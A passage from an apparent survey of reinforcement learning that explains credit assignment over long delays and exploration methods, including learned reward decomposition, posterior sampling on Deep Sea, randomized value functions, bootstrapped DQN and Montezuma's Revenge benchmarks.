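Here $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward explained by the current state, and each $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much those earlier contributions count. After training, the agent receives $c(s_t)$ as an extra reward as soon as it enters a state. It can then get credit for clearing a slalom gate immediately, without the finish-line penalty having to propagate back through hundreds of updates.

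They tested this first on Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch 20 falling balls and learns only at the end how many it caught. A standard agent called IMPALA averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps. With the extra reward, it caught all 20 after 60 million. The learned reward rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss.

In another task, the agent can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps collecting apples for a reward of 1 each, and finally reaches a door that gives 5 if it has the key. A high discount factor helps little here, because it also makes the key's estimated value depend on how many apples happen to appear. IMPALA collected the apples but did not reliably fetch the key, whereas with the extra reward it did both.

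In Skiing, Raposo and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward alone, without the game's own reward. Their agent reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, while Agent57's best run had needed 43.5 billion. IMPALA without the learned reward failed. These figures come from the best runs, and results varied considerably with the random seed and settings. The method assumes that each past state matters for only one later moment, which suits a game with a single penalty at the finish better than many other tasks.

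### When one number per episode is enough

The final penalty in Skiing is the sum of the penalties for each missed gate, so with enough different runs, a learner can estimate every gate's penalty by regression. For example, if a run that misses gates 3 and 7 is penalised 1,000 points, and one that misses only gate 7 is penalised 500, then the penalty for missing gate 3 must be 500. Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor analysed this kind of feedback in 2021, with random noise added to the sum.

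Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, proved that an agent can learn even if it only hears "good" or "bad" at the end. They assume that the probability of a good label is

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the episode's states and actions, $\phi(\tau)$ describes that record as a list of numbers, and *w* is a list of unknown weights. The agent estimates *w* from past labels and explores optimistically, much like UCB-VI. Its total shortfall over *N* episodes grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

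One weakness of the guarantee is a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because the label carries little information when success is almost certain or almost impossible. Computing which policy to use in each episode may also be impractical. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for cases where the features add up over the steps and the agent can explore all the features.

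In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how many episodes a learner needs when it sees only each episode's total reward. Their learner is *offline*, meaning that it has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of *H* steps, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with per-step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hardest case is a fixed chain with one state per step and two actions, so there is nothing to explore and no uncertainty about where actions lead. The extra factor of *H* comes entirely from adding the rewards together, like the factor of 20 in the ski calculation.

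Online results have a similar dependence on the horizon. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* gives an optimal total shortfall of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ over *K* episodes for an agent that already knows how its actions move it between states. Reaching an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

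In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie argued that learning from outcomes need not be much harder than learning from per-step rewards. Their argument applies to offline learning when the data includes, often enough, whatever any candidate policy would do. They were comparing polynomial with exponential difficulty, so their conclusion allows for an extra factor of *H*. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that collect their own data. Their algorithm needs about $C H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring a factor for the complexity of the functions it learns, which is within about a factor of *H* of a comparable method with per-step rewards.

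The number *C*, called *coverability*, is small when a single mixture of experience can cover everything that any policy might do. Without that condition, the gap can become exponential. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks described by *d* numbers. An agent needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if it sees a reward after each step, but exponentially many in *d* if it sees only the total reward.

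This can happen, for example, when rewards cancel. Suppose the first reward rises as an action more closely matches a hidden direction in *d*-dimensional space, and the second falls by the same amount until the match is close, then levels off. An agent that sees the first reward can quickly work out the direction. The total is the same for nearly every action, so an agent that sees only the total has to find a close match by chance, and the fraction of actions that match closely shrinks exponentially with *d*.

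In Ren and Xie's exponential case, an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the outcome is the product of the step results rather than their sum. Any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even if the data covers every individual action well. This is the combination lock again, with recorded attempts instead of live ones. If the data included the result of each step, a single episode would be enough to work out the whole code, since with two actions a failed step means the other action was right.

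Adding "no mistakes so far" to the state description turns this outcome into an ordinary reward at the last step. But the data then no longer covers what the learner needs, because the best policy always ends in that state, while episodes in random data almost never do.

Skiing is a favourable case under these results because its penalties add up. If the game rewarded only runs with no missed gates, a skier with a 50% chance of passing each of 20 gates would succeed about once in a million runs.

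### How much information an episode carries

A pass-or-fail result has only two possible values, so it carries at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin flip. In 2025 this became an argument about why reinforcement learning is inefficient, and why it can work while changing very little of a language model. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* summarises Yingru Li's version, in which each episode of policy-gradient training provides about one bit.

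The exact amount depends on the probability of success *p*:

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 bit only when *p* is 1/2. At a 1% success rate it is 0.08 bits, and at one in a million it is 0.00002 bits. *sft v rl* (2025) reports Ahmad Beirami's view, which contrasts this with a correct example from a teacher. Such an example carries about 20 bits if random attempts succeed once in a million times.

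The argument gives a minimum number of episodes, and the true number can be far higher. A 20-step lock with two actions per step has a 20-bit code, so an agent that sees only pass or fail needs at least about 20 episodes. Even if it never repeats a failed code, it needs about 500,000 on average, because nearly every failure was almost certain in advance and gives it almost no information.

The limit of one bit per episode also applies only to the reward. An agent that can see its position on the lock can work out which moves were right, so it opens the lock in about 11 episodes on average, fewer than it would need if it learned only one bit per episode. In Skiing, the final penalty itself carries more than one bit, since a count of missed gates from 0 to 20 can carry up to 4.4 bits.

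*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs on the task of memorising a number between 1 and *N*. As predicted, a learner told the number needed a fixed number of episodes, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needed a number proportional to *N*. The second learner gains much less than one bit per episode. A number between 1 and 1,000 contains about 10 bits, and a learner told "too high" or "too low" could find it in about 10 guesses by halving the range each time, but one told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500.

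If training supplies few bits, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store what the model learns. Meta's *TinyLoRA* method fits this prediction. With it, a language model reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning changed only 13 parameters. The result is weaker evidence for the one-bit limit than it seems, because the model may already have learned most of the necessary skill in earlier training.

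### Wayfarer: learning skills that last several steps

Another approach to long delays is to have the agent make fewer decisions, each covering more time steps. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent called Wayfarer that discovers its own multi-step skills, called *options*. A skill might be "climb down the ladder", which the agent can choose in the same way as a single joystick move.

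Wayfarer trains three neural networks at once. The first learns features of the screen that change slowly during play. If a game has two rooms joined by a door, the slowest-changing feature is low in one room and high in the other, and changes mostly at the door. A skill that increases this feature therefore takes the agent through the door, even if the agent has never received a reward on the other side.

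The first network is also trained to predict the agent's action from an earlier and a later screen, to keep the features from tracking slow changes unrelated to the agent, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. The second network learns ten skills, two for each of the five features. One skill in each pair is rewarded for raising the feature's value and the other for lowering it.

The third network estimates how much game reward will follow from each of the 18 joystick actions and 10 skills. When the agent chooses a skill, that skill selects its actions and has a 20% chance of stopping at each decision, so it lasts five decisions on average. The third network also learns from the individual actions taken while a skill is running. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent tended to use skills in newly discovered rooms and single actions once a room was familiar.

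Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for hard exploration or delayed rewards, with the same settings for every game and five runs on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It did better overall than Rainbow and IQN, two improved versions of DQN, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The biggest gains were in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The comparison may understate Wayfarer's lead over Rainbow and IQN, because they played under somewhat easier conditions, without the random repeated actions that Wayfarer faced.

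Lintunen and Machado tested what the skills contributed by removing parts of the agent and training each version three times per game, for half as long. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without skills, but its mean score was only 1.21 times as high. The skills helped, but much more in some games than in others.

The evidence that the skills helped with credit assignment is weaker. In one version, the agent used skills only when exploring at random and never learned their values. It did about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. However, this version also explored with epsilon-greedy, whereas the full agent explored by adding noise to its network. When both versions used epsilon-greedy, learning the skills' values seemed to improve the overall results only slightly.

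Credit assignment is the main difficulty in Skiing, one of Wayfarer's worst games. Wayfarer's median score was −29,730, far below random play, while Rainbow scored −14,734. Wayfarer uses a discount of 0.99 and does not clip rewards, so by the earlier calculation it should prefer to stall once it expects to miss two gates. Its score is equivalent to 297 seconds, close to the length of a 4,500-decision run by a very slow skier. Skills that last five decisions do not change this, because the discount still applies at every decision and each update uses rewards from only three decisions before relying on an estimate.

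Rainbow's better score probably doesn't mean that it learned to pass the gates. Because it clips rewards, it is trained only to reach the bottom quickly. A skier who went straight down in 33 seconds and missed 20 gates would score about −13,300. Lintunen and Machado used the same discount factor for all ten games, so their experiment does not show whether Wayfarer's skills would help in Skiing with one high enough to make finishing worthwhile.

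## Deep Sea: exploring by acting on a sampled hypothesis

Wayfarer commits to a skill for about five decisions at a time. An agent can also commit to a guess about the whole environment and act on it until the episode ends. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy problem called Deep Sea to show why this helps. Deep Sea resembles the combination lock, except that every step towards the reward is penalised and the reward itself may turn out to be a penalty.

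### The grid

Deep Sea is a grid of *N* rows and *N* columns. A diver starts in the top left corner and sinks one row per step, moving one column left or right at the same time, so an episode lasts *N* steps. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each is equally likely, and the contents stay the same from one episode to the next. To open the chest, the diver has to move right at every step, because a single move left puts it out of reach. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$ and each move left gives 0, so an episode that ends in treasure has a return of 0.99.

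The agent controls the diver with two buttons, one for left and one for right. The assignment varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn it by pressing the buttons. Without this scrambling, a neural network's random starting weights could happen to make it always press the same button and solve the task without learning anything.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability $2^{-N}$. With 50 rows, it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average.

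### Why ordinary exploration fails

Until the agent has opened the chest, it estimates the value of the contents as zero, halfway between treasure and bomb, while the trip carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value therefore avoids the chest and never finds out what is in it. Epsilon-greedy does worse than choosing actions at random, as it does on a combination lock where its default action is always wrong.

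A more careful agent might try an action only when it expects to learn something from it immediately. In Deep Sea, this agent would learn what the two buttons do in the starting cell and then stop moving right, since another move right would incur a penalty and reveal nothing new about that cell. The agent lacks what Osband and colleagues call *deep exploration*, the ability to carry out a plan of many steps to reach something informative.

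Forming hypotheses about the chest does not help if the agent keeps changing them. Suppose that before every step it chooses at random whether to assume the chest holds treasure or a bomb, then moves right if it assumes treasure and left otherwise. It moves right with probability 1/2 at each step, so its chance of reaching the chest is again $2^{-N}$. If it chooses once per episode instead, it heads for the chest in about half of all episodes.

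### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling* turns this into a general method. Its basic idea dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for choices without delayed consequences, like the slot machine levers. Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and then repeats four steps:

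1. Draw one environment at random from the current distribution.
2. Work out the best policy for that environment.
3. Follow this policy for a whole episode.
4. Update the distribution using what happened, which gives the *posterior*.

A three-row Deep Sea is small enough to work through by hand. Call the buttons A and B, and suppose that the chest holds treasure and that the buttons for "right" in the three cells on the way to it are B, A and B. The agent knows the rules of the grid but not these four facts. Each has two possibilities, so it starts with 16 equally likely hypotheses. The buttons in the other cells do not affect the return, so they can be left out. One possible run goes as follows:

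| Episode | Hypothesis drawn | What the agent does | Return | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, B; treasure | Presses A and moves left | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | B, B, A; bomb | Presses A to avoid the chest | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | B, A, A; treasure | Moves right twice, then left | −0.007 | 2 |
| 4 | B, A, B; treasure | Opens the chest | 0.99 | 1 |

The first episode rules out every hypothesis in which A means right in the starting cell. The agent learns nothing from the second, because it sampled a hypothesis in which the chest holds a bomb and already knew how to avoid it. In the third, it guesses the second button correctly and the third incorrectly, but learns the correct third button from the mistake. Only the chest's contents are then unknown, and the agent opens the chest the next time it samples a hypothesis with treasure inside. From then on, it samples the true environment every time.

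Random play would need only eight episodes on average for a grid this small. The difference appears on larger ones:

| Way of exploring | Episodes needed | With 50 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming treasure until proved wrong (optimism) | at most about $N$ | 50 |
| Posterior sampling | at most about $2N$ on average | 100 |
| Random buttons, or a new hypothesis at every step | about $2^N$ on average | $10^{15}$ |
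| Always taking the best-looking action | never learns | never learns |

Optimism does slightly better here because it never wastes an episode on the bomb hypothesis. Posterior sampling's main advantage is that it is easier to compute. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, point out that the agent has to solve only the one environment it samples. Many optimistic methods have to search a whole family of plausible environments for the one with the highest achievable return.

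### How much reward the agent loses while learning

Theorists measure the method by its *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always following the best policy. The 2013 proof starts from a simple observation. Let $M$ be the true environment, $\tilde M$ the one the agent draws, and $\pi$ the best policy for $\tilde M$. Given everything the agent has seen, $M$ and $\tilde M$ have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable return is the same in both on average. Hence

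$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(M) - V^{\pi}(M)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(\tilde M) - V^{\pi}(M)\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible expected return and $V^\pi$ is the return of the policy $\pi$. The left side is the regret of one episode, which the agent cannot calculate because it doesn't know the best policy. The right side is the gap between what the agent's policy would earn in the drawn environment and what it earns in the real one. If the gap is large, the agent is visiting states about which its hypothesis is wrong, and the data it collects there corrects the posterior.

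From this, Osband and colleagues derived a regret over *K* episodes of order $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with *K*. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes once *K* is large, which has the same order as the lower bound that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved for every algorithm. Several earlier results had come closer to this rate than the 2013 bound, but only for restricted priors, such as ones in which learning about one state reveals nothing about another.

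Both bounds hold for any prior, but only on average over environments drawn from that prior. They give no guarantee for an agent whose prior rules out the true environment. They also assume that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior and plan perfectly in the sampled environment. The bounds are loose for easy tasks. For a 50-row Deep Sea, the 2026 bound gives at least tens of millions of episodes, even without constants and logarithmic factors, while the method needs about 100.

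### Sampling values instead of environments

A robot with a camera cannot keep a probability distribution over every possible environment, nor can it exactly solve an environment sampled from one. *Randomized value functions* avoid both problems because they don't need a model of the environment. The agent randomly samples a plausible estimate of the return each action will bring, then acts on that estimate for a whole episode.

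The difficulty is producing estimates that vary by the right amount. *Randomized least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI), the method that Osband and colleagues analyse, does it by adding noise to the agent's records. Before each episode, the agent adds a random number $z_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance *v*, to every reward it has recorded. It then recomputes all its values from the altered records. With a table of values and a weak prior, the new estimate for an action it has taken *n* times in state *s* is

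$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i + z_i + \max_{a'}\tilde Q(s'_i,a')\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward on the *i*-th occasion and $s'_i$ the state that followed. The noise in this average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{v/n}$. If *v* is 1, an action tried once gets an estimate that is off by about 1 in either direction, while an action tried 10,000 times is off by about 0.01. The noise shrinks at the same rate as the bonus in UCB-VI, but it can be negative as well as positive.

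The estimate for one state depends on the estimates for the states after it, so noise at a rarely tried action near the end of the grid also changes the values of the actions that lead there. In some episodes the noise makes that action look very good, and the agent goes all the way there to try it. This only works if the agent uses the same $z_i$ for a given record throughout the calculation. If it drew fresh noise for every step of planning, high and low draws would partly cancel, and the distant action would rarely look good enough to try.

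RLSVI has a regret bound of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, where *S* is the number of possible states at each step. The proof assumes a particular prior in which every state and action is independent of the others.

On Deep Sea, the theory predicts that the learning time of RLSVI with a table will grow no faster than about $N^5$, and the growth in Osband and colleagues' experiments roughly matched this. On a ten-row grid, RLSVI had less regret than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, but more than exact posterior sampling. With a limited number of features in place of a table, its learning time grew only at about $N^2$, but the experimenters had built the features so that some combination of them gave exactly the right values. When they added random errors to the features, RLSVI tolerated small errors but failed with large ones.

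The theory is less helpful for choosing how much noise to add. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) compares RLSVI, UCB-VI and a third algorithm on grids of 25 and 30 rows, with the amounts prescribed by theory divided by 70,000. Without that reduction, none of the three learned even a five-row grid. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) reports that RLSVI failed in a variant of Deep Sea where the bottom row leads back to the top, settling on always moving left as the grid grew.

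### Bootstrapped DQN

RLSVI recomputes its estimates from all past data before every episode, which is too slow for a large neural network. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) instead train several estimates in parallel. A shared part of their network processes the image and feeds *K* separate outputs, called heads, each of which estimates the value of every action. At the start of an episode the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end. All the heads can learn from the resulting data.

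The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical technique that measures uncertainty by repeating an estimate on random subsets of the data. Each head can train on its own random half of the episodes, so the heads' estimates agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. Each head also computes its learning targets from its own earlier estimates, so if it overestimates a distant state, the overestimate spreads back to the states that lead there, much as noise does in RLSVI.

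Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. They compared an agent that kept one head for the whole episode with one that picked a new head at every step and one that took a majority vote of the heads. All three used the same network, but only the first learned long chains. As with the Deep Sea hypotheses, having several estimates was not enough, and the agent had to stick with one of them.

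### Random prior functions

Bootstrapped DQN can fail to explore, especially when rewards are sparse. If every reward so far has been zero, every random subset of the data also contains only zeros. All the heads can learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, and it then has no reason to go there. The heads' random starting weights make their predictions differ for a while, but training can remove those differences.

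Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by giving each estimate a second network with random weights that never change. The agent uses the sum

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the network that learns and $p_k$ is the fixed one. Suppose the true value of an action is zero and $p_k$ happens to output 0.3 for it. After enough visits, $f_k$ learns to output −0.3, and the sum is correct. For an action the agent has never tried, $f_k$ has had no such correction, so the sum stays random. If it comes out at 0.5 for one of the estimates, then the agent will go and look whenever it follows that one, even if getting there has a small cost.

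The 2018 experiments tested an agent with 20 estimates on Deep Sea grids of up to 60 rows, with treasure always in the chest. Learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, so a grid twice as wide took about eight times as many episodes. Random play takes $2^N$ episodes, or about $10^{18}$ for 60 rows. The same agent without the fixed networks beat epsilon-greedy but could not learn the large grids. An agent with an exploration bonus also did much worse than the full agent, even though it had the exact number of visits to each state.

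Osband and colleagues also tested a harder version of the pole-and-cart task, in which the pole starts hanging down. The agent received a reward only while the pole was upright and steady near the middle of the track, and a small penalty for moving the cart. Neither DQN with epsilon-greedy nor bootstrapped DQN without the fixed networks ever earned a positive reward. Bootstrapped DQN with the fixed networks learned to swing the pole up and balance it. If the fixed networks' outputs were too small, the agent learned to keep still, and if they were too large, training took longer to correct for them.

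### From the grid to Atari

The results on Atari were more modest. In 2016, Osband and colleagues ran bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 games. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were about the same as DQN's. In most of the games where DQN fell short of human performance, bootstrapped DQN did too.

In Montezuma's Revenge, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But bootstrapped DQN did not learn to fetch the key reliably. In Frostbite, it reached the second level much sooner than DQN, but then its performance collapsed because training became unstable. Osband and colleagues attribute these problems to instability, reward clipping and long gaps between rewards. They suggest replaying surprising experiences more often, so that a rare success has more effect on training.

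The 2018 agent included that kind of replay. Osband and colleagues found that the fixed random networks could determine whether the agent explored Montezuma's Revenge successfully, though they ran each setting only three times.

The gains are smaller partly because, as the 2016 paper notes, many Atari games give rewards along the way to the best policy, so epsilon-greedy already does well. In the games that need deep exploration, the agent's prior is probably part of the problem. The ideal posterior sampler for Deep Sea has the layout of the grid built into its prior and has to learn only about the buttons and the chest, so it needs about 120 episodes for 60 rows. An agent with random networks has none of this information, and its learning time grows as $N^3$ instead of *N*. In Montezuma's Revenge, a random function of the screen is as likely to predict a high value for an empty corner as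 for a key.

*A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that posterior sampling can match the theoretical guarantees of optimism for many ways of representing values. But nobody knew how to run either approach efficiently in such general settings.

### Language models that carry out posterior sampling

A language model has already learned a good deal about keys, locks and English words, so it could supply a more useful prior. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling in words, without instructing any of them to explore. The posterior is a written summary of what the agent has learned and how uncertain the rest is. One model writes a specific hypothesis based on the summary, a second chooses actions as if that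 hypothesis were true, and a third revises the summary after the episode.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the summary describes which letters the agent has confirmed or ruled out, and a hypothesis is a single candidate word. The agent had six attempts to find a five-letter word. In a similar game, it had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, out of 720 possibilities. Posterior sampling did better in both games than three other designs for language-model agents. In Wordle, the best of those three was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it ran on the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

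These games do not test deep exploration, since the agent learns after every digit or letter whether it was right. A better test is RiverSwim, where an agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim against the current, which often fails, for a reward of 1. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river to three positions to save money. GPT-4o could not keep its summary accurate enough, but with o1-mini the method did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling. An agent using Reflexion, a rival design in which the model writes itself advice after each episode, stopped trying to swim upstream after failed attempts and settled for the small reward. On a longer river, the o1-mini agent's planning also failed. Both models date from 2024, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

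In Arumugam and Griffiths's other experiments, the steps were only approximate. On a slot machine with five levers, the model that was supposed to draw a random hypothesis usually favoured the lever that had paid best so far. They had to raise the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes its output more random, to get enough exploration. With that change, it beat ordinary posterior sampling over 100 pulls.

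In a customer service task, the agent had to find the cause of a customer's problem, starting from a list of likely causes written by GPT-4o. The list sometimes omitted the true cause, which breaks the assumption behind the regret bounds, and the agent then did not clearly outperform its rivals. When the experimenters made sure the list included the true cause, without saying which one it was, the agent did far better than its rivals. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the written posterior as a compromise that gives up statistical rigour to make the method practical.

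*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots whose policies take camera images and a written instruction. The method varies how the robot approaches the task by drawing a differently worded prompt, instead of adding randomness to the robot's movements. A model that can interpret images then uses the results to choose the next prompts. The paper compares this to posterior sampling, although the method keeps a distribution over prompts rather than over possible environments. The method can find a first success only if some prompt already leads the robot to one.

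## Montezuma's Revenge as a test of exploration

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game in which the player guides an explorer through an Aztec pyramid full of traps. It became the best-known test of exploration in reinforcement learning because agents that played many other Atari games well scored nothing on it. Scores later rose to more than 10,000, partly through better exploration and partly through far more training. A 2020 comparison found that the exploration methods behind this rise helped little on other games.

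### The first room and the rest of the level

The explorer starts near the top of the first room and has to fetch a key from a ledge, then carry it back to one of two locked doors. The route to the key goes down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a moving skull and up a third ladder. The key is worth 100 points and opening a door is worth 300. The game gives no reward before the key, and a mistake takes away a life but no points.

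The first level has 24 rooms. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) maps them as a pyramid with rows of three, five, seven and nine. The explorer starts in the middle of the top row and completes the level at the left end of the bottom row. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards.

The reward in Montezuma's Revenge is deceptive as well as sparse. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward.

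### Why early agents scored zero

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the first key as the product of five smaller chances, one for each of the three ladders, one for the rope and one for the skull. Random play gets the key about once in half a million steps. If each attempt lasted 100 steps, that would be one success in 5,000 attempts, which is what five stages would give if each had about a 1 in 5.5 chance of success. Random play leaves the room only once every few million steps.

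DeepMind's 2015 DQN agent trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, and scored zero. Purely random play would have reached the key about 100 times in that many decisions. DQN explores less than random play because it acts mostly at random only at the start of training, then takes the action it rates highest about nine times in ten. Until it has found a reward, those ratings are arbitrary, so it is like an epsilon-greedy agent on the combination lock whose default action is wrong. Even if DQN had reached the key by luck, it would not have learned much from it, because it learns from random samples of its last million steps and picking up the key is only one of them.

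With enough data, ordinary agents can reach the first rewards. Burda and colleagues ran PPO without any special exploration method on 128 copies of the game at once, for 1.97 billion frames, and it averaged 2,497 points. They note that several other ordinary agents reliably reach about 2,500, so the zero scores of early agents were not purely a failure of exploration.

UCT, a planning method, also scored zero, although it had a perfect simulator of the game. Before each move, UCT tries many continuations from the current position and picks the move that leads to the most reward. It looks only a limited distance ahead, and if no continuation reaches the key, every move looks equally good. It then makes an arbitrary move and searches again from the new position, so it can easily undo its progress. Unlike the agent that used resets on the combination lock, UCT does not save its furthest position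 and return to it.

People explore the game differently from learning agents. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) observes that a human player presses only up or down on a ladder and knows what keys and doors are for, without having to learn either from the game. The average human score in these comparisons is 4,753.

### Sticky actions

The Atari console has almost no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Researchers used to guard against this by making the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. In 2017 Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed a stricter test, *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of the agent's new choice. If a route needs 20 changes of action at exact moments, all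 20 happen on time in only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of attempts, so the agent has to watch the screen and correct itself.

Salimans and Chen tested an agent that had scored 74,500 after learning from a recorded demonstration. Random waits at the start made little difference, but sticky actions cut its average score to 10,000. They add that sticky actions also lower human players' scores, though by less.

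Most Atari games are less sensitive to sticky actions. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that they left the mean and median Atari scores of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, essentially unchanged. Sticky actions probably matter more in Montezuma's Revenge because a single late jump can kill the explorer and rewards are far apart.

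In the original game, an agent can get a high score just by finding one sequence of actions that works. With sticky actions, it needs a policy that can recover when things go slightly wrong, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Scores without demonstrations

Most of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from agents with an exploration bonus, which shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so the agent keeps moving on to new places. Visit counts are a poor measure of familiarity in an Atari game because almost every screen is new. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) notes that a bonus based on these counts is the same nearly everywhere and gives the agent no direction. The methods below differ mainly in what they use instead of visit counts to estimate familiarity.

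Bellemare and colleagues estimated it with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen and measured how much that probability rose after the model saw the screen once more. If the probability of screen *x* is $\rho$ before and $\rho'$ after, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.001 to 0.0015, the pseudo-count $\hat N$ is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100, because the model has little left to learn about that screen. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, or about 0.035 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

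After 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points over five runs after 100 million frames, in a version of the game that repeated actions with probability 0.25. One run consistently scored 6,600. Later papers use different scores for this agent as a baseline. Burda and colleagues list 3,700, whereas Salimans and Chen list the best run's 6,600.

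The result also depended on details that have little to do with counting. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to A3C, another learning algorithm, it averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames, but only 143 if they treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training. Burda and colleagues suggest a reason. If a player's future rewards stop at "game over", the player becomes too cautious to attempt something like a risky jump towards a secret room. They therefore let the bonus, but not the game's own reward, carry over from one game to the next.

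*Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained on the screens the agent has seen to predict those numbers, and its error is the exploration bonus. The error is small on familiar screens and larger on new ones. The method averaged 8,152 points with sticky actions after 1.97 billion frames, well above the human average. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In one longer experiment, a run visited all 24, completed the level once and scored 17,500.

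Burda and colleagues found that the agent rarely completed the level because the bonus was enough to make it investigate nearby objects but not save keys for doors it would reach much later. Once it had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. These situations remained unfamiliar because they were dangerous and therefore rare in its experience.

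Scores varied widely between runs. In one setting, Burda and colleagues got noticeably different averages from five runs and from ten. They think the cause was mostly a few early choices, such as whether the agent left the first room to the left or to the right. Small differences between averages of three or five runs therefore mean little. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an average score of 11,618 over three runs, with sticky actions and after 2 billion frames, for a method that rewards the agent for moving the part of the screen it controls to new places.

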